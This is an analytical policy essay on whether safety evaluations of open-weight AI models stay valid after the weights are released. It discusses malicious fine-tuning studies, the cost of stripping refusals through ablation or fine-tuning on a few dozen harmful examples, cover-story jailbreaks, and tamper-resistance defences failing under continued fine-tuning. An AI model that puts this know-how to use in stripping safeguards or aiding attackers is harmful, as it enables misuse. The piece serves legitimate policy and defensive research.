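A regulator who accepted all of this could record a test result in dollars. The certificate might state that skilled testers, using the methods known in March, could not remove the model's safeguards for less than $500. This would be more informative than a refusal rate because it describes what happens when people tamper with the model, but it wouldn't show how long the $500 figure will remain accurate.

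To estimate how long the barrier will last, the regulator would need to know how fast the cost of stripping falls as computing gets cheaper and methods improve. Suppose the cost halves every H years. If it starts at c, it stays above a person's spending limit w for H × log₂(c/w) years. With a starting cost of $500 and a limit of $20, that is about 4.6 years if the cost halves every year, or 14 months if it halves every three months. The testers measured c in March, but the regulator can't work out H from their results. The cost may also fall unevenly, since one free and easy tool could take it below $20 overnight.

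Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens if somebody discovers a way around all the safeguards of a hosted model at once. With their example figures, the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit, because attempts at large-scale harm take time. They propose that the company respond within one month by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. Part of their case for this plan is that nobody outside the company seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. Once the weights are public, that assumption no longer holds and the company can no longer use either remedy, although three months might still give a government time to prepare for misuse.

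## The case that it depends on what was verified

A certificate for an AI model may record several findings. The inspector might confirm which file she tested, count how often the model refused dangerous requests, check the developer's account of its training, and report what a skilled team could get the model to do after removing the safeguards. Publishing the weights invalidates some of these findings but not others, so there need not be a single answer for the whole certificate.

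| Claim | What would make it false | What release does to it |
|---|---|---|
| This file is the tested snapshot | Any change to the file | Nothing, since anyone can check the hash at any time |
| The model refuses dangerous requests | Tampering or careless fine-tuning | Anyone can now make it false for their own copy |
| The developer trained the model in the declared way | Nothing that happens later | Nothing, but it covers only the developer's own training |
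| Even after tampering, the model cannot do X | An attack stronger than any the testers tried | Nothing directly, but many more people can look for such an attack |

### Testing each claim against release

The claim about the file's identity is the safest of these and the narrowest. The measured refusal rate applies to any copy whose hash matches, but nobody can work out the refusal rate of a copy with a different hash from the certificate.

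Releasing the weights cannot change how the developer trained the model, but a verifier can't check that training from the weights alone. Tse and colleagues point out that most models people call open source come without their training data or training pipeline, so the verifier still needs the developer's records.

Even a true account of a model's training may reveal little about what the model can do. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it pre-trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model without that reduction. It would have been wrong to infer from the training records that gpt-oss was worse at biology.

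The claim that the model cannot do X even after tampering is different because it already allows for what release makes possible. Let W be the published weights, A the set of changes that an attacker with a given budget can make, and s(a(W)) the score on task X of the copy that results from change a. The claim is that

max s(a(W)) < T, over all a in A

where T is the score at which the model becomes dangerous. A refusal test measures the score only for W itself. Release lets anybody choose a change from A, but the claim covers every change in A, so it is as true the day after release as it was the day before.

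Nobody can try every change. Testers try some and report the highest score they reach, but the true maximum may be higher. Tse and colleagues say simulated tampering gives tighter upper bounds on worst-case behaviour than ordinary tests can. That is right only if real attackers won't do much better than the testers did.

Attackers can also build on other people's work. If ten groups each spend $1 million improving a released model and publish the results, an eleventh group starts with $10 million of work already done. The testers may have assumed an attacker with only $1 million. Some of the ten groups may mean no harm, because dangerous abilities can be a by-product of fine-tuning a model for general science or for defending computers, as Wallace and colleagues note.

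### How OpenAI looked for the worst case

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues ran a worst-case evaluation in which they trained the model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field. They call this method malicious fine-tuning.

They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars. On RAND's scale, that budget is larger than a crime syndicate's. They also assumed the attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's most effective training methods.

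The tests covered biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks whether a model could improve itself, but the team didn't test this because they thought gpt-oss was far from dangerous in that area and that a little more training would not change that.

For biology, the team trained gpt-oss to answer specialised questions while searching the web. Early experiments showed that it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The team therefore used o3, a more capable OpenAI model whose weights are not public, to insert errors into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

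They then compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse. It beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 (a leading open-weight model of the time) with web browsing.

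OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level for biology, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. But the margin was probably modest, because the company had treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in July 2025.

For cybersecurity, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and tested it on harder ones meant for professionals. Its score rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. Needing that many attempts might suit an attacker searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

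Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available in open models but did not substantially advance them. The finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. The researchers had not fine-tuned the other open models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added.

The team also tested a near-final version of gpt-oss rather than the file OpenAI published. The two files would have different hashes, so a strict verifier would reject a refusal rate measured on the near-final version. The mismatch matters less for a limit on capability. If an attacker's extensive training could not push the model past the threshold, the developer's last adjustments are unlikely to have done so.

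### Whether gpt-oss is still the only case

Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of that was reported to have undergone adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They repeated the claim in an August 2026 version of the paper, but it no longer holds. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes such tests on the company's own models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, and explains that the tests informed the decision to release them.

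Thinking Machines trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and tested them on weapons and hacking. These versions gave no more help than existing open-weight models. The test was narrower than OpenAI's, since Thinking Machines describes removing the refusals but no extra training in biology or hacking. The result is therefore weaker evidence about an attacker who trains the model further in those areas than about one who only removes its refusals.

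A certificate for a worst-case result should therefore name the attacker that the testers assumed and list the kinds of tampering they tried. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls current testing methodologically immature and says it lacks a systematic way to describe attackers. Casper and colleagues note that research has focused on fine-tuning, although people can also alter a model by merging it with another, deleting some of its weights or changing its internal activity as it runs.

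Both companies ran these fine-tuning studies on their own models, so a foreign government might not accept the results. The UK AI Security Institute recommends audits with full access to the model, because testers who can only send requests and read answers cannot assess what modifying the model would do. Once the weights are public, any government can run such an audit without asking the developer, but a bad result would come too late to stop the release.

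### How much of a good result is due to refusal

A model may do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge because it lacks the answers or because it withholds them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to tell these apart. It defines the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

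They measured it for ten models from two families, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. They removed the models' refusals in two ways. One was to fine-tune the models on 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers. The other was refusal ablation, which finds the direction in a model's internal activity that goes with refusing and, without any training, edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce it.

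The researchers scored knowledge (K) and willingness (C) separately. They measured knowledge with harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects related to weapons, and read each answer from the probabilities the model gave to the four options, so that a refusal could not hide the answer. They measured willingness by counting how many openly dangerous requests the model complied with. They estimated dangerous capability as K × C.

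On the biology questions, K rose from about 55% in the smallest Llama-3 model to about 85% in the largest, and stripping hardly changed it. C was typically below 5% in the original models and as high as 95% in the stripped ones. Because K stays the same, the gap is simply

K × (C after stripping − C before stripping)

Suppose that stripping the safeguards raises C from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest model. The smallest model's score then rises from 0.03 to 0.52, and the largest model's from 0.04 to 0.81. The increase grows with model size because refusals hold back more knowledge in a larger model. A test with the safeguards in place would make the two models look equally safe and miss nearly all of the difference between them.

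By the same figures, refusal accounted for about 95% of the good result. That share is the gap divided by the score after stripping, which simplifies to 1 − (5% ÷ 95%) because K cancels out. A verifier who recorded only the original score would be relying on refusals for 95% of the reduction from 0.81 to zero, and tampering removes that part.

These scores are rough estimates of danger. A model that guessed at random would still get a quarter of the multiple-choice answers right, so it would score 0.25 if it complied with every request. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate may be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. It may be too low where fine-tuning damages the model, since the fine-tuned versions usually did 10 to 30 points worse on harmless trivia. Refusal ablation largely avoided this damage, but the researchers could not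 apply it to the largest model. Neither model family had defences against tampering, and other families may show a different pattern.

The tests of gpt-oss show that refusals can also account for more of a model's low score in one subject than in another. The released model scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer them. It never refused on the hacking tests, so its low scores there already reflected what it could do. A verifier could reasonably have applied the original hacking scores, but not that biology score, to copies with the refusals removed.

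Testers sometimes use an easier correction and leave out the questions that the model refused. The AI company Reflection does this in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), where its model Beam answered 37.9% of a set of advanced biology questions correctly, or 39.8% without the refusals. The correction works tolerably when a model refuses 5% of the questions, as Beam did, but it can't be used when a model refuses all of them, because no answers remain to score.

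### How a capability result ages

A worst-case result can go out of date even though the published file never changes, because the set of changes that attackers can make keeps growing. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may have underestimated gpt-oss:

- Their training data had gaps. They had plenty of cryptography puzzles, for example, but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.
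- The model worked with basic tools. Other researchers had obtained better results from systems that keep track of progress and hand parts of a task to helper models.
- Somebody could train the model on the weapons-related documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

Each of these points becomes harder for the testers over time, as people collect more data and build better tools. Methods of drawing out a model's abilities improve too. Casper and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on a few examples, combined with longer reasoning, raised a model's scores well above those its developer had advertised. They call such untapped ability a capability overhang and say that researchers understand it poorly in open-weight models.

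Some evidence suggests that the gpt-oss result was fairly stable when OpenAI obtained it. In cybersecurity, the team tried three other methods, including letting the model choose the best of several possible next steps, and none added more than four percentage points. But these methods date from 2025, and their results cannot show how much later methods would add.

If the tampered model scores m points below the dangerous level, and better methods add g points a year, such a result lasts m/g years. With a hypothetical threshold of 60 and a worst-case score of 45, that is three years if methods add five points a year, and one year if they add 15. The decline is gradual only on average, since a single new technique could erase the whole margin at once. Still, this result has some margin, whereas a refusal result stops applying to a copy as soon as someone removes the refusal behavior from it.

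Retesting also becomes useful again, because attackers start from the published file. A regulator could pay a team to attack the same snapshot every year with the latest methods, and use the results to estimate g. If the team passed the threshold, Tse and colleagues say, the response would have to shift to the wider ecosystem. A government could, for instance, tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA, one of the societal defences they list. Officials could use the expiry date to plan when such measures should be ready.

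Only reassuring findings become outdated in this way. If testers get a model to do something, people with the same weights and methods will always be able to get it to do the same thing.

Comparisons with other models go out of date in another way, because the set of available models changes. In 2025 OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In November 2026 Reflection compared Beam with twelve models, which included gpt-oss-120b but none of those three. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens, all 13 models scored between 48% and 61%, while a score of 31% is already better than the median expert's. A new model can therefore score far above the median expert and still add little to the capabilities of models that people can already download.

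As better models arrive, the study's comparison of gpt-oss with other models becomes more reassuring, because an attacker has less reason to choose gpt-oss. But the study's finding about the model's absolute limits gets weaker as methods improve, so a certificate would need to list the two findings separately.

Some of the evidence behind such comparisons is also thin. Reflection gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Half used Beam and half used a rival open model, Kimi K3. Seventeen scored zero, and one person accounted for about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped novices, but acknowledged that the sample was small and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

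### What to check before release

A developer that hosts its model can retest it every six months and withdraw it if the result is bad. If new methods add 15 points a year to its score, the model needs a margin of 7.5 points to last until the next test. A released model needs a margin that lasts as long as people find it useful, and over four years at the same rate that would be 60 points. The same worst-case score may therefore justify hosting a model but not publishing its weights.

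Tse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through different reasoning. They would treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a hosted one, because more people can modify it and nobody controls where they use it. Under their framework, developers would fully release a model only if the risk was broadly acceptable both for the model itself and for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions. They would give riskier models a restricted or gradual release, and suspend the release of any that crossed a red line.

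Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose a tiered system on the same principle. A model's openness would depend on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety, rather than on ideology, precedent or commercial pressure. They would not apply one rule to every open model, since the smallest hardly need the scrutiny that the most advanced do. Among the ten text models most downloaded from Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others.

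Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first tested it in controlled settings, other users then gained access over the network, and Z.AI released the full weights once the safety evaluations were complete.

Thinking Machines suggests a further stage before the weights are released, in which outsiders fine-tune the model on the developer's computers. This would test a worst-case claim in practice, since many people could try to alter the model while the developer could still watch them and revoke access. Casper and colleagues observe that a developer using this stage would typically not want to restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse. The test could still miss people planning serious harm, who have good reason to wait for the weights.

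All of these schemes are voluntary. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing, but the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* points out that such decisions rest on the developer's judgement alone, without shared standards. One company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

A worst-case evaluation also supports release only while its results are reassuring. Wallace and colleagues warn that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models may reach OpenAI's High level. Thinking Machines decided to release Inkling partly because people could already download models of similar strength, and it expects the balance to change as its models approach the frontier. If testers find that a tampered model can do something dangerous, that finding will still hold after release, but it is a reason to withhold the weights.

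## What removing safeguards costs, and how far defences raise the price

Since 2023, researchers have been measuring how much it costs to remove a model's safeguards, and their results range from a few cents to several thousand dollars. The strongest version of the view that assurance ends at release assumes that anyone can do it in minutes for a few dollars.

Removing a model's safeguards takes money, time and some skill. An attacker also has to find harmful examples or specialist texts to train on, and may damage the model's general abilities in the process. A defence can increase one of these burdens without changing the others.

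### From a few cents to thousands of dollars

In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the safety training of Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, using one chip and a budget of less than $200. In 2024 Dmitrii Volkov did the same to its successor, Llama 3, also on one chip. This took one minute for the version with eight billion weights and 30 minutes for the one with 70 billion. If a high-end chip rents for $2 an hour, those two runs would cost about three cents and one dollar.

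If the earlier team spent its whole $200, the price for a model of this size halved about every seven weeks for about a year. But the $200 was a ceiling, and the team may have spent much less, in which case the price fell more slowly. The rate stopped mattering once the price reached a dollar, because few people who would pay 50 cents for a stripped copy would refuse to pay a dollar.

In a May 2026 test by the Financial Times and the AI security company Alice, removing a model's safeguards took under ten minutes. Timings like these generally cover only the run that worked and leave out the hours that somebody spent learning what to do. They are also a poor guide to the time needed for models too large for one chip.

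*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) gives the best figures for a large current model. It describes tests at Anthropic of GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in August 2026. The model can build complete cyberattacks on its own. On one test, it produced a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations.

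The Anthropic team also made a stripped copy by editing the weights. This took about 2,200 chip-hours, or roughly $4,400, and Anthropic estimated that a team that had done it before would need about 600 chip-hours, or $1,200 (Vonk, 2026, *Open weights, no brakes*). The original model scored about 90% on three public tests of refusing harmful requests. The stripped copy scored 3%, 2% and 12% (Wright, 2026, *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China*), and Anthropic found no significant loss of ability.

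| Model | Computing | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | One chip | Under $200 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 1 minute on one chip | About $0.03 at $2 an hour |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 30 minutes on one chip | About $1 at $2 an hour |
| GLM-5.3 (2026), Anthropic's attempt | 2,200 chip-hours | About $4,400 |
| GLM-5.3 (2026), estimate for an experienced team | 600 chip-hours | About $1,200 |

As Vonk points out, Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that open weights are unsafe, because it keeps its own weights private and competes with Z.AI. A low estimate of the cost of removing safeguards would serve that interest, but Anthropic's estimate is far higher than the earlier ones, which makes it easier to believe.

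Removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 cost between 1,200 and 4,400 times as much as removing them from Llama 3 70B. Size alone can hardly explain the difference, since a model twenty times as large as Llama 3 70B would cost only about $20 if the cost rose in proportion to size. Trial and error probably explains part of it, because Anthropic thinks an experienced team could cut the cost by nearly three-quarters. Very large models also cause practical problems. Dombrowski and colleagues could not apply refusal ablation to the largest of their ten models, which had 405 billion weights.

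Removing safeguards from GLM-5.3 therefore costs more than "a few dollars" and takes longer than "minutes". The 2,200 chip-hours take about a day and a half on 64 chips, or more than eleven days on eight. But the argument that a shelf life is meaningless depends only on removal taking less time than the interval between inspections, and eleven days is short compared with six months or a year.

The higher price matters more to the argument about deterrence. On RAND's scale, even the lower figure of $1,200 exceeds the budget for an amateur attempt, but it is well within a professional opportunist's $10,000. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 would-be modifiers, that price would stop all but ten. Anyone who succeeded would then have to keep paying for the data-centre hardware that GLM-5.3 needs, and Vonk describes this remaining barrier as a rental bill.

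An attacker may not need to edit the weights. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% of runs with a cover story, which costs nothing to make up, and in 92% with another method that left the weights unchanged. The edited copy complied every time. For an attacker who can tolerate an occasional refusal, the $4,400 copy adds little to what a cover story achieves. The same tricks failed against Anthropic's hosted models with their safeguards on. A regulator estimating the cost of getting past a model's safeguards would have to use the cheapest method that works well enough, and removing them is not the cheapest such method for GLM-5.3.

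### How much skill it still takes

Removing a model's safeguards once required someone who knew how to train models. Fine-tuning methods that adjust only a small set of added weights have since reduced the computing needed, and ready-made software has reduced the programming. In *TAMPERBENCH*, a large study of tampering, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used a program to search for the most effective settings, which a specialist would once have chosen by experience.

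The first attempt on GLM-5.3 used 1,600 more chip-hours than the estimate for a practised team, so inexperience cost roughly $3,200. That was for professional AI researchers. A beginner might waste much more, or give up when the job failed on a rented cluster for reasons he did not understand. A model whose weights fill 141 files also has to run across many chips at once, which takes skill to set up.

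AI agents could do much of that work. In one of Anthropic's sessions, a researcher had GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack. This took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of the researcher's attention, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.AI's prices. Fine-tuning a model is more routine than attacking a browser, and agents have far more examples of it to learn from, so an agent that can attack a browser could probably help with fine-tuning too.

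That is an inference from a different task, though, and the agent's supervisor was an expert who could judge the result. The Chrome session therefore shows how much of an expert's time an agent saves. Testing whether the skill barrier has gone would require giving beginners an agent and a budget, then counting how many produce a working copy with the safeguards removed. The barrier is probably close to nothing for a model that fits on one chip, but it may still stop many people for a model the size of GLM-5.3, at least until agents can rent and manage the hardware reliably.

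The skill needed to remove refusals is also distinct from the skill needed to make a model more dangerous. OpenAI assumed a budget of perhaps seven figures for making gpt-oss more dangerous, but merely stopping a model from refusing costs less.

### A stripped model that still works

Someone can always remove a model's refusals by training it so crudely that it stops producing sensible answers. The model may still count as harmful on an automatic test, even though it would be useless to a criminal. Good studies of tampering therefore measure general ability as well as harmfulness.

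Hossain and colleagues did this for 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights each. Five were versions of one Llama model to which other researchers had added defences. Of the nine kinds of tampering the team tried, six were malicious fine-tuning, two were fine-tuning on harmless material, and one disturbed the model's internal activity while it ran, without changing the weights.

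The program tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of a model with a kind of tampering, about 7,500 trials in all. The researchers discarded every result in which the model had lost more than 10% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and kept the most harmful of the rest. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied with dangerous requests and how specific and convincing its answers were.

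Every model's worst score exceeded 0.74. Models with seven or eight billion weights and no added defence had worst scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Tampering does not account for all of this, since one Mistral model already scored 0.64 before it was tampered with.

Without the cap on lost ability, the most harmful version of one Qwen model answered only 18% of the general questions correctly, down from 59%. A study that reported only harmfulness would have counted that badly degraded model as a success for the attacker.

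Fine-tuning on harmless material also raised harmfulness, with little loss of ability. On the undefended Llama model used as the comparison for the defences, the two harmless kinds of fine-tuning produced an average harmfulness score of 0.35. The researchers were searching for the worst outcome, so a typical company adapting a model to its own documents should see less damage, though that damage would involve no expense beyond the fine-tuning itself.

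Hossain and colleagues ran a smaller test on two larger models, with 30 combinations of settings and only 64 harmful examples. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights reached 0.86 and a Llama model with 70 billion reached 0.93. Both scores were higher than those of the eight-billion-weight models in the same families under the same kind of tampering. Within this range, a larger model costs more to fine-tune because it has more weights, but its refusals are no harder to remove. It is less certain how far this holds for models as large as GLM-5.3, although Anthropic's stripped copy also kept its abilities.

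### How defences try to raise the price

Zloczower and colleagues distinguish between two types of defence against malicious fine-tuning. *Anchoring* defences try to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour. *Self-destruction* defences let the model learn it, but are meant to make its general abilities collapse in the process. An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defence would only need to prevent one of the two.

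Developers build these defences in several ways. One is to train the model to refuse while disturbing it. The developer changes the weights or the internal activity by a limited amount, finds the change that does the most damage, and trains the model to behave well in spite of it. In symbols, the developer chooses the weights θ to make

max L(θ + δ), over all δ in Δ

as small as possible, where L measures how badly the model behaves, δ is a change and Δ is the set of changes the developer allows for. (Some versions disturb the internal activity instead, but the idea is the same.) The protection covers changes inside Δ. An attacker who keeps training will eventually move the weights outside it.

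Other defences are meant to remove what an attacker could restore through fine-tuning. RepNoise, for example, pushes the model's internal activity on harmful text towards random noise.

A third approach is to rehearse the attack, as Henderson and colleagues did with their self-destructing models. The developer simulates some harmful fine-tuning, which turns the weights θ into θ′, and then minimises

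L(θ) + λR(θ′)

where R is a penalty on whatever the developer does not want to see after the attack, and λ sets how much it counts. The choice of R decides which kind of defence results. Booster penalises a simulated harmful step for making progress, which is anchoring. CTRAP trains the model so that, after such a step, it answers ordinary conversation with nothing but an error message, which is self-destruction. In both cases the rehearsal is short, because the developer has to repeat it throughout training.

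A defence can also make a model self-destruct without simulating the attack during training. A defence called SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. An attacker who tries to train the model to give harmful answers instead is supposed to damage its general ability to follow instructions.

Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. Under full-strength tampering, four of the defences left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. Two others cut the Llama models' general scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, about the level of guessing, but average harmfulness after the attack was still at least 0.70.

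The best result came from TAR, another defence that trains the model against simulated attacks. A version published by its developers lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12. But before any tampering, that version scored about 0.18 on general questions, against 0.45 for the undefended model, partly because it answered in the wrong format and partly because it gave wrong answers. The defence therefore reduced the model's score by 60%, while attacks were allowed to reduce it by no more than 10%.

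The same defences worked better against much weaker tampering, limited to 64 training steps on data that was 2% harmful examples. After some adjustment, Booster cut the harmfulness of one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07 under these conditions. Such tampering is closer to a careless user training on data with a few bad examples than to a deliberate attack. A developer who mostly fears accidents could reasonably use such a defence if it doesn't reduce the model's abilities too much.

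### What happens when the attacker keeps training

Casper and colleagues observed that designers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while later outside tests find that the best defences withstand several hundred. Each step adjusts the weights once, after the model processes a small batch of examples.

Zloczower and colleagues tested whether defences survive an attacker who simply keeps fine-tuning. They applied six defences separately to each of four models with seven or eight billion weights. They then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful requests paired with helpful answers, going through the whole set three times in 3,375 steps. They did this at three learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights, for a total of 72 defended runs. At 21 points in each run, they measured harmfulness, on the same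 kind of 0-to-1 scale, and general ability.

Harmfulness rose in every run, by an average of 0.372 (range 0.022 to 0.520). On Llama 3.1, at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model finished at 0.528, so the defences were making almost no difference by the end.

The average hides some very different outcomes. All of the following come from runs at the highest learning rate.

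| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | Rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | Fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | Fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | Fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

Vaccine and VAA both train the model to stay safe under disturbance, and VAA gives extra weight to the safety examples that the model currently handles worst. With Vaccine on Llama 2, the attack fully succeeded and also made the model better at general questions. With CTRAP on Zephyr, the attack modestly reduced the model's ability. With VAA on Qwen3, the attacked model did about as well as guessing on tests where most questions offer four choices. That run counts as one of the 72 in which harmfulness rose, but an attacker would not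 want the resulting model.

VAA on Zephyr is the clear exception. Harmfulness stayed below 0.07 at every learning rate, although undefended Zephyr was among the more harmful models at the outset. The defence lowered general ability at release to 0.425, against 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. Training lasted only three passes through the data, so no one knows whether the defence would have held for longer. The same defence failed to keep harmfulness down on Qwen3, so a developer could not have predicted the good result from the method alone.

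The individual figures deserve some caution because Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once, with one set of harmful examples. Unlike Hossain and colleagues, they did not search for the most damaging settings, so their final scores may understate what a persistent attacker could reach. The direction of the result is still hard to dispute, since it was the same in all 72 runs.

How long the defences delayed an attack is perhaps the more useful measure for anyone relying on cost to deter attackers. In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so the defences would have added very little to an attacker's costs.

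### Leaving the knowledge out

All of these defences are meant to guard something the model already contains. Filtering the pre-training data avoids that problem. O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtering holds up, using biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself as a stand-in for the dangerous kind.

Their filter has two stages, because checking hundreds of millions of documents carefully would take too much computing. The first stage clears any document that contains fewer than two words from a list of specialist terms, such as names of pathogens. This cleared about 92% of the pre-training documents. In the second stage, a small language model, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, classifies the remaining documents by whether they actually contain the unwanted knowledge. The whole procedure used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model.

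The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data. For another, they skipped the filter's second stage and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the main collection and a slightly larger share of the material used at the end of training. They used a milder filter for the others.

A model can score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

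To test tamper resistance, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on scientific texts about the filtered subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models still resisted relearning the material, whereas the best earlier defences added after pre-training had failed with less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

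The researchers also tried to teach a model false biology, thinking that errors would be harder to correct than gaps in its knowledge. This had no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test. They suspect the false texts still taught the models enough about the style of the subject to guess better.

The filter failed when the missing information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well because they could use facts in the abstract that they had never learned in training. Circuit breaking prevented this, and a model with both defences resisted a wider range of attacks than a model with only one. No combination withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

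How serious this is depends on what the attacker has to supply. If he can find the right paper, he can also read it, and O'Brien and colleagues note that a model with a search tool would then give him limited extra help. A non-expert could pick the answers to the test questions out of the abstract, so the test does not measure how much a strong model could help someone who gave it fifty papers and asked it to work out which steps were missing. A model that reasons well but has a gap in its knowledge might help him a good deal.

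OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that partial filtering may also achieve much less than the strong version tested here. Filtering works only for harms that depend on specialist knowledge. A model can write a threatening message without any, and the knowledge it uses to attack software overlaps heavily with what it needs to write software.

### What 10,000 steps costs

The 10,000 steps of fine-tuning that O'Brien and colleagues ran took about 17 hours on two chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $68, or two-thirds of a cent per step. Casper and colleagues likewise note that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars.

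At this rate, the 3,375 steps that Zloczower and colleagues ran against each defended model would cost about $23, and probably less, since each of their steps used less text. A defence that holds for several hundred steps adds a few dollars to the attacker's cost. The computing needed for each step is roughly proportional to the number of weights in use, so the same 10,000 steps on a model ten times as large would cost around $700. That would begin to deter a casual modifier, but mostly because of the model's size.

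Searching for good settings multiplies these amounts. At $23 an attempt, someone who needs 40 attempts, the most Hossain and colleagues allowed for each pairing, would pay up to $920. Stopping bad attempts early would reduce that cost, and other people's work may already show which settings to use.

Computing power is therefore a weak barrier on models of this size, even with the best defences that developers can add after pre-training. Data might be a stronger barrier, depending on what the attacker wants to restore. Removing refusals takes very little data. Hossain and colleagues used 64 harmful examples on their largest models, and Dombrowski and colleagues used 51. The 9,000 pairs in the longer attack came from a public research collection. Researchers publish such collections so that developers can test their models, but attackers can use them just as well to remove safeguards.

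Restoring knowledge that a developer filtered out takes far more text, and the text has to contain that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used a specialist collection of about 24,000 documents, and their attack still did not fully restore the knowledge. The collection's owners share it with people who register for access. An attacker without access would have to assemble something similar from the scientific literature and would need to know enough biology to choose well.

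An attacker might have to train the model on far more data than this attack used. If the flagged documents were about as long as the others, the strong filter removed roughly 47 billion of the 550 billion tokens. The attack put back 305 million, less than 1% of that amount. Training the model on 47 billion tokens at the same price per token would cost about $10,000.

This estimate is probably too high, because the filter was deliberately over-cautious and most of what it removed was ordinary science that an attacker could do without. It could be too low if a model learns less well from text added after the rest of its training. For a model with 6.9 billion weights, the computing needed to undo the filter costs more than $68 and perhaps less than $10,000, and both figures would be about ten times higher for a model ten times as large. That is a much better barrier than any refusal provides.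 A certificate for such a model would have to state how much specialist text the testers trained it on, and how good that text was, because the dollar figure alone would be little guide to what an attacker with better text could do.

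## Whether stripped copies reach casual users

Only the person who removes a model's safeguards has to spend the time and money to do it. If that person posts the stripped copy online, everyone else only has to find, download and run it. Anyone who relies on the time and money required to deter casual users therefore has to explain what happens once even one person shares a stripped copy.

### The price of a download

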